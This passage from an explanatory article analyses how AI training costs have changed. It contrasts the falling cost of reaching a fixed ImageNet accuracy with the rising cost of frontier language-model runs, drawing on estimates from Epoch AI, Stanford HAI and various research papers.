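Across the full range of accuracy thresholds, the choice of threshold can change the halving time by a factor of ten, but nearly all of that change comes at the top, close to the best accuracy anyone had achieved. Between 60% and 80%, the halving time barely changes. DAWNBench's target corresponds to about 76%, so the threshold is probably a minor source of error for the ImageNet cost series. It would matter much more for a forecast about the best models of the day.

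*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) still uses the nine-month figure, together with an estimate of 8.4 months for language models, to forecast AI progress.

### Does the rate depend on the size of the run?

All these estimates treat algorithmic progress as a single rate that applies to both small and large training runs. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested that assumption on language models in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. An earlier study had estimated that such models became 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed well-known improvements from a small modern model, one at a time and together, and measured how much more compute it needed. In total, the improvements they tested reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of 10.

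The team traced most of the missing gain to the switch from LSTMs to transformers, which began around 2017. The LSTM is an older type of network for processing text, and the transformer underlies today's language models. The transformer's advantage grew with the size of the run. The transformer needed about 8 times less compute than the LSTM to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Extrapolated to 2023 budgets, an early transformer's advantage was about 350-fold. For small runs, the team estimated that algorithms might have improved only 20-fold over the period, less than the 32-fold improvement that Moore's law gives for chips in ten years.

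The weak point is that the team extrapolated results from small experiments across about five orders of magnitude of compute. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* raises this objection and adds that the team did not test the effect of better training data. Epoch AI's best guess is that the compute needed for a given capability falls about tenfold a year, with an 80% interval of twofold to 50-fold. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the language model that reached each level of ability with the least training compute, and suggests that the fall might be as fast as 60-fold a year.

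DAWNBench's record series follows the best entry at each date, so it falls faster than the cost of a typical run. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) found a gap of this kind among 809 language models released between late 2022 and early 2025. Progress shared across the industry reduced the compute needed for a given score 7.5-fold, but the smallest model from a major developer to pass a modest fixed score needed 50 times less compute than the first one to pass it. With small developers included, the factor was close to 8,000.

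Epoch AI's tenfold rate matches ARK's number from 2020 but can't be used to defend that number, because it covers language models, whose developers can choose better training data. Epoch AI suspects that much of the gain comes from better data. *Pretraining progress is mostly data* reports that better data contributed more than better model designs in its tests of methods from 2019 to 2025. Entrants in an ImageNet contest all train on the same photographs, so they can't cut costs by choosing better data.

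A closer comparison is GPT-2 XL, a language model of fixed size that OpenAI released in 2019. In *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, Gundlach split its training cost in much the same way as the cost formula above. Training the model originally cost an estimated $43,000 to $50,000, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy reproduced it for $672 in 2024. Cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of about 10 and fewer operations for about 3, which leaves a little over 2 for fuller use of the chips and other savings. Gundlach warns that some of the inputs could be wrong by a factor of four. Taken at face value, the figures imply that the cost fell by a factor of about 2.3 to 2.4 a year, almost the same as the 2.4 implied by OpenAI's figures for ImageNet.

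The estimates of algorithmic progress also agree. For language models trained with about 10^18 operations, Gundlach estimates a gain of 1.58-fold a year, which halves the computation needed every 18 months. Training a ResNet-50 for 90 epochs also takes roughly 10^18 operations, and Hernandez and Brown's halving time at that level was 17 months. The match may be partly luck, since the networks perform different tasks. For runs 100,000 times larger, Epoch AI calculates from the Gundlach team's experiments that the gain would be 2.23-fold a year. If that is right, the ImageNet rate is a fair guide to other small training runs but understates progress in the largest ones.

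## How can the same result get cheaper while the largest training runs cost more?

In 2017, the cheapest ImageNet classifier entered in DAWNBench cost $1,112.64 to train, and the original transformer cost about $670, according to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025). By 2021, training a classifier to the same accuracy cost $4.59. In 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a transformer that cost an estimated $79 million to train. Training costs fell for the classifier because its accuracy target stayed the same, but rose for language models because developers kept building larger ones that could do more.

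The ImageNet series tracks fixed-accuracy cost, the cost of training a model to a fixed level of accuracy. Frontier training cost is the amount spent on training the largest or most capable models of a given year. Cheaper computing automatically lowers fixed-accuracy cost, but frontier training cost also depends on how much computing developers decide to buy.

### How both trends fit together

Since the bill for a run is its operations multiplied by the price of each, spending changes each year as follows:

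growth in spending = growth in compute ÷ gain in hardware price-performance

Stanford HAI reports that the compute used to train the largest language models outside China has grown about fivefold a year since 2018, while the price of hardware with a given performance falls 30% a year. A dollar therefore buys 1.43 times as many operations each year, so spending on the largest runs should grow about 3.5-fold a year (5 ÷ 1.43). Compute for the largest Chinese models grew only threefold a year from late 2021, which implies that spending on them roughly doubled each year.

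Newer data lead to almost the same result. In *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, Epoch AI still estimates that training compute grows fivefold a year, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI finds that chip performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, with an interval of 36% to 66%, so the price of an operation falls by about a third each year. With these inputs, spending grows 3.4-fold a year, and pairing the most extreme values gives a range of 2.4-fold to 4.4-fold.

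Algorithmic efficiency doesn't appear in the formula because it changes how much a developer gets from each operation, not what the operation costs. Suppose two developers each start with a $10 million run. One repeats its result three years later, and the other increases compute fivefold every year. Both benefit from the 30% yearly fall in prices and from algorithmic progress, which OpenAI found halves the compute needed for a given result every 16 months.

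| After three years | Repeating the old result | Building the largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Operations | 4.8 times fewer | 125 times more |
| Price per operation | 66% lower | 66% lower |
| Cost of the run | $720,000 | $429 million |

The second developer gains just as much from better algorithms. With the old methods, a model as good as the $429 million one would have cost about $2 billion. The developer uses the saving to train a better model rather than to spend less.

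A developer could use the saving to cut its training budget. Stanford HAI cites a reported cost of about $6 million for DeepSeek-V3, a strong Chinese language model from December 2024, although critics say this leaves out salaries, equipment and research. Most leading developers have instead kept raising their budgets. Language models improve fairly predictably with more compute, so a company that held its spending flat would fall behind competitors that spent more.

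Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) calls the wider pattern a "Classic Jevons Paradox", in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use. Computing costs are falling, but usage is growing faster. This explanation fits the data, but the fit doesn't establish that cheaper computing caused spending to grow. Investors' expectations and competition between companies would also raise budgets, even if chip prices stayed the same.

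### What the largest runs have cost

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023), by Ben Cottier, gave an early estimate of how fast training costs were growing. Cottier converted the estimated compute of 124 systems published between 2009 and 2022 to dollars using the general trend in GPU prices. He assumed that developers replaced their chips every two years and ran them at 35% of peak speed. On this basis, training costs grew about 3.2-fold a year (90% interval: 2.8 to 3.7). For 25 unusually large systems from late 2015 onwards, they grew only 1.6-fold a year (1.3 to 2.5).

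The low growth rate for large systems depended heavily on where the sample began, because early Go-playing programs such as AlphaGo Zero used so much compute that later systems looked modest beside them. Cottier recognised this problem but still concluded that costs were growing more slowly for large systems. Extending the slow trend gave $80 million for a large system at the start of 2030, but at least one run had already cost about six times that by 2025. Cottier's best-guess forecast was much closer, because Cottier used judgement to adjust the trend and started from $380 million in 2025.

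In *The rising costs of training frontier AI models*, Cottier, Rahman and colleagues (2024) studied 41 models that were among the ten largest by compute at release. They used prices for the actual hardware where they could, and counted electricity and the value the chips lost during training towards the cost of each run. At their rate of depreciation, a new chip bought for $10,000 loses about $800 in a 90-day run. They found that costs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016, with a 90% interval of 2.0 to 2.9. Estimates based on cloud rental prices grew at a similar rate, 2.5-fold a year, but were about twice as high.

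The measured growth rate of 2.4 is well below the 3.5 from the formula, probably in part because the samples differ. The fivefold growth in compute applies to language models, whereas the cost study also includes systems such as AlphaZero, which plays board games. Developers also switched to chips that do low-precision arithmetic much faster, a one-off saving that a steady price trend doesn't capture. Cottier's team also had to estimate the cost of Google's chips, because Google doesn't sell them. Without the models trained on those chips, the growth rate rises to about 3.

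The cost of a single model is much less certain than the trend, mainly because people count different things. The published figures for GPT-4 differ by a factor of 20:

| What the figure covers | GPT-4 | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Chip depreciation and electricity, final run | $40 million | Cottier and colleagues |
| Cloud rental price, final run | $79 million | Stanford HAI |
| Chip depreciation, including experiments | $90 million | Cottier and colleagues |
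| OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's description | Over $100 million | Stanford HAI |
| Buying all the hardware | $800 million | Cottier and colleagues |

DAWNBench also used cloud rental prices for a single run, so $79 million is the fairest figure to compare with $4.59. The $800 million figure is more relevant to a company deciding whether it can afford to enter the business, unless it can rent the machines.

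The largest run with a public estimate is Grok 4, which Elon Musk's company xAI released in July 2025. Epoch AI put its training cost at $490 million, based on 246 million hours on Nvidia's H100 chips at about $2 an hour. A separate calculation from depreciation and electricity gave the same total. But both calculations depend on the same estimate of chip-hours, which comes largely from vague statements by xAI. From GPT-4 to Grok 4, training cost grew 2.2-fold a year if GPT-4 cost $79 million, or 2.9-fold if it cost $40 million. Both rates are consistent with the trend Cottier's team measured.

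That trend would bring the costliest run to about $1 billion by the start of 2027. Public estimates hadn't reached that by the summer of 2026. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* tracks the record cost in Epoch AI's database, and in July the most expensive run was still only about ten times as costly as GPT-4. The database may be missing the largest runs. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in July 2024 that runs costing around $1 billion were already under way, and developers have since disclosed less about how they train their models.

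Companies' total spending is easier to follow. According to Epoch AI's *The finances of AI*, Anthropic paid almost $10 billion for computing and infrastructure between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in the whole of 2023. Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI committed to about $50 billion for 2026. These totals include the cost of experiments and of running models for customers, so they are a poor guide to the price of one training run. Epoch AI estimates that in 2024 OpenAI spent roughly $5 billion on compute for research and development, of which about $500 million went to the final training runs for its released models.

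### How the AI Index and the press presented costs

The AI Index featured the falling cost of ImageNet training in its 2022 edition, but from 2023 it turned to the rising cost of large models. For the 2024 edition, it worked with Epoch AI to estimate training costs from cloud rental prices, and it updated the estimates a year later. Stanford HAI's 2025 figures include $160,000 for the 2019 language model RoBERTa Large, $192 million for Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra in 2023, and $170 million for Meta's Llama 3.1-405B in 2024.

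The same edition still tracked the cost of a fixed result, but for using models rather than training them. Using a model that matched GPT-3.5, OpenAI's leading model of late 2022, cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. Stanford HAI said this fall of more than 280-fold took about a year and a half, although the dates are 23 months apart.

The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* charts compute, power use and carbon emissions but has no section on training costs. It notes that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose training dataset sizes or training times for several of their largest models. This makes outside estimates less reliable. The report estimates that training Grok 4 emitted 72,816 tons of carbon dioxide, less than half of Epoch AI's figure of about 150,000 tons.

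In the economics chapter, Stanford HAI charts what whole companies spend on compute each year. OpenAI's spending rose from $5.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and Anthropic's from $2.5 billion to $6.8 billion. The AI Index changed what it measured between the 2022 and 2026 editions, so a reader who compares them could wrongly conclude that AI training had stopped getting cheaper.

When VentureBeat reported on ARK's tenfold claim in 2020, it warned that the most advanced models were still expensive to train. The $12 million it reported for GPT-3 was about 1.6 million times the ImageNet record of $7.43. The warning was a better guide to the next few years of frontier spending than ARK's rate, which applied only to repeating an old result.

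### Wider access and a moving frontier

The best argument for tracking the cost of reaching a fixed accuracy is that it shows when more people can afford an ability that was once expensive. Only a handful of companies can afford to train a $79 million model. If the same result later costs $1 million, universities and small firms can train their own versions, and governments worried about misuse have many more developers to monitor.

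Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, open with the ImageNet figures and build a simple model of what follows from them. An investment of *i* dollars buys a number of operations, *f*ₕ(*i*), that depends on hardware prices. Algorithms then turn those operations into performance, *p*:

*p* = *f*ₐ(*f*ₕ(*i*))

Both functions improve over time, so reaching a given performance costs less, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. The same sum also buys better performance, which they call the performance effect.

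Suppose a large laboratory can spend $100 million on a training run, a smaller company $10 million and a university group $1 million. If the cost of a fixed result falls 2.4-fold a year, the company can match the laboratory's first model after 2.6 years and the university group can match it after 5.3 years. But when the company matches that model, the laboratory can still spend ten times as much, and its $100 million buys a run that would have cost $1 billion at the start. If the laboratory also raises its budget 2.4-fold a year while the company's stays flat, it can spend a hundred times as much as the company by then.

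This explains why falling costs don't necessarily let smaller developers catch up, although the result depends on a few assumptions. The basic model assumes that all developers have the same access to new chips and algorithms. Pilz and colleagues argue that large developers may keep some improvements to themselves, which would widen the gap. But the gap can close if a task has a performance ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been over 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer brings a meaningful advantage.

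Abilities also spread faster than training costs suggest, because people don't have to retrain a model that someone else has released. Epoch AI finds that the best open models that run on a single consumer graphics chip trail the frontier by a year or less on several measures, much less than the 2.6 years in the example, and the user pays nothing for the training. The cost of training to a fixed result is most useful for predicting when a determined group could build a model without anyone's permission, and less useful for predicting when the public can use one.

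### Is image classification a fair sample?

ImageNet training is reasonably representative of small training jobs. It uses the same kinds of chips as larger runs, so it benefits from the same hardware improvements, and the long-run fall in its cost is close to the one estimated for GPT-2. But training a ResNet-50 on ImageNet takes only roughly 10^18 operations, while Epoch AI puts Grok 4 at about 5 × 10^26, or 500 million times as many.

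Some costs of the largest runs hardly exist at smaller scale. The cheapest ImageNet entries ran on one machine, whereas frontier developers have to connect thousands of chips. Cottier and colleagues attribute 17% of the average frontier run's hardware and energy cost to the network between servers. They also found that research staff, whose salaries don't fall with chip prices, accounted for 29% to 49% of the full cost of developing four large language models.

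The performance ceiling is a more serious problem. By 2021, the best systems had reached 98.8% top-5 accuracy on ImageNet, so a developer with a thousand times the budget could have gained at most 1.2 percentage points, and few people had a reason to spend millions on that. Developers had more reason to spend on language models, because larger runs kept producing models that could do new and commercially valuable things. ImageNet clearly shows the access effect, but by then it could show little of the performance effect.

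"The same result" is also harder to define for a language model. An ImageNet score measures the task a classifier trained for, but a language model trains mostly by predicting text, and people then judge it by exams, programming problems and other tests that each cover a small part of what it can do. Stanford HAI reports that OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, an open model with nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, gets comparable scores on several benchmarks because its training data was carefully selected. It may still be worse than Grok 4 at other tasks.

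The measured rate of cost decline can depend heavily on the choice of test. Stanford HAI cites an Epoch AI estimate that the price of using a language model at a fixed level of performance falls 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the task. That estimate doesn't cover training, but the rate for training a model to ARK's "GPT-3 level" could also depend on the test, because ARK doesn't define that level.
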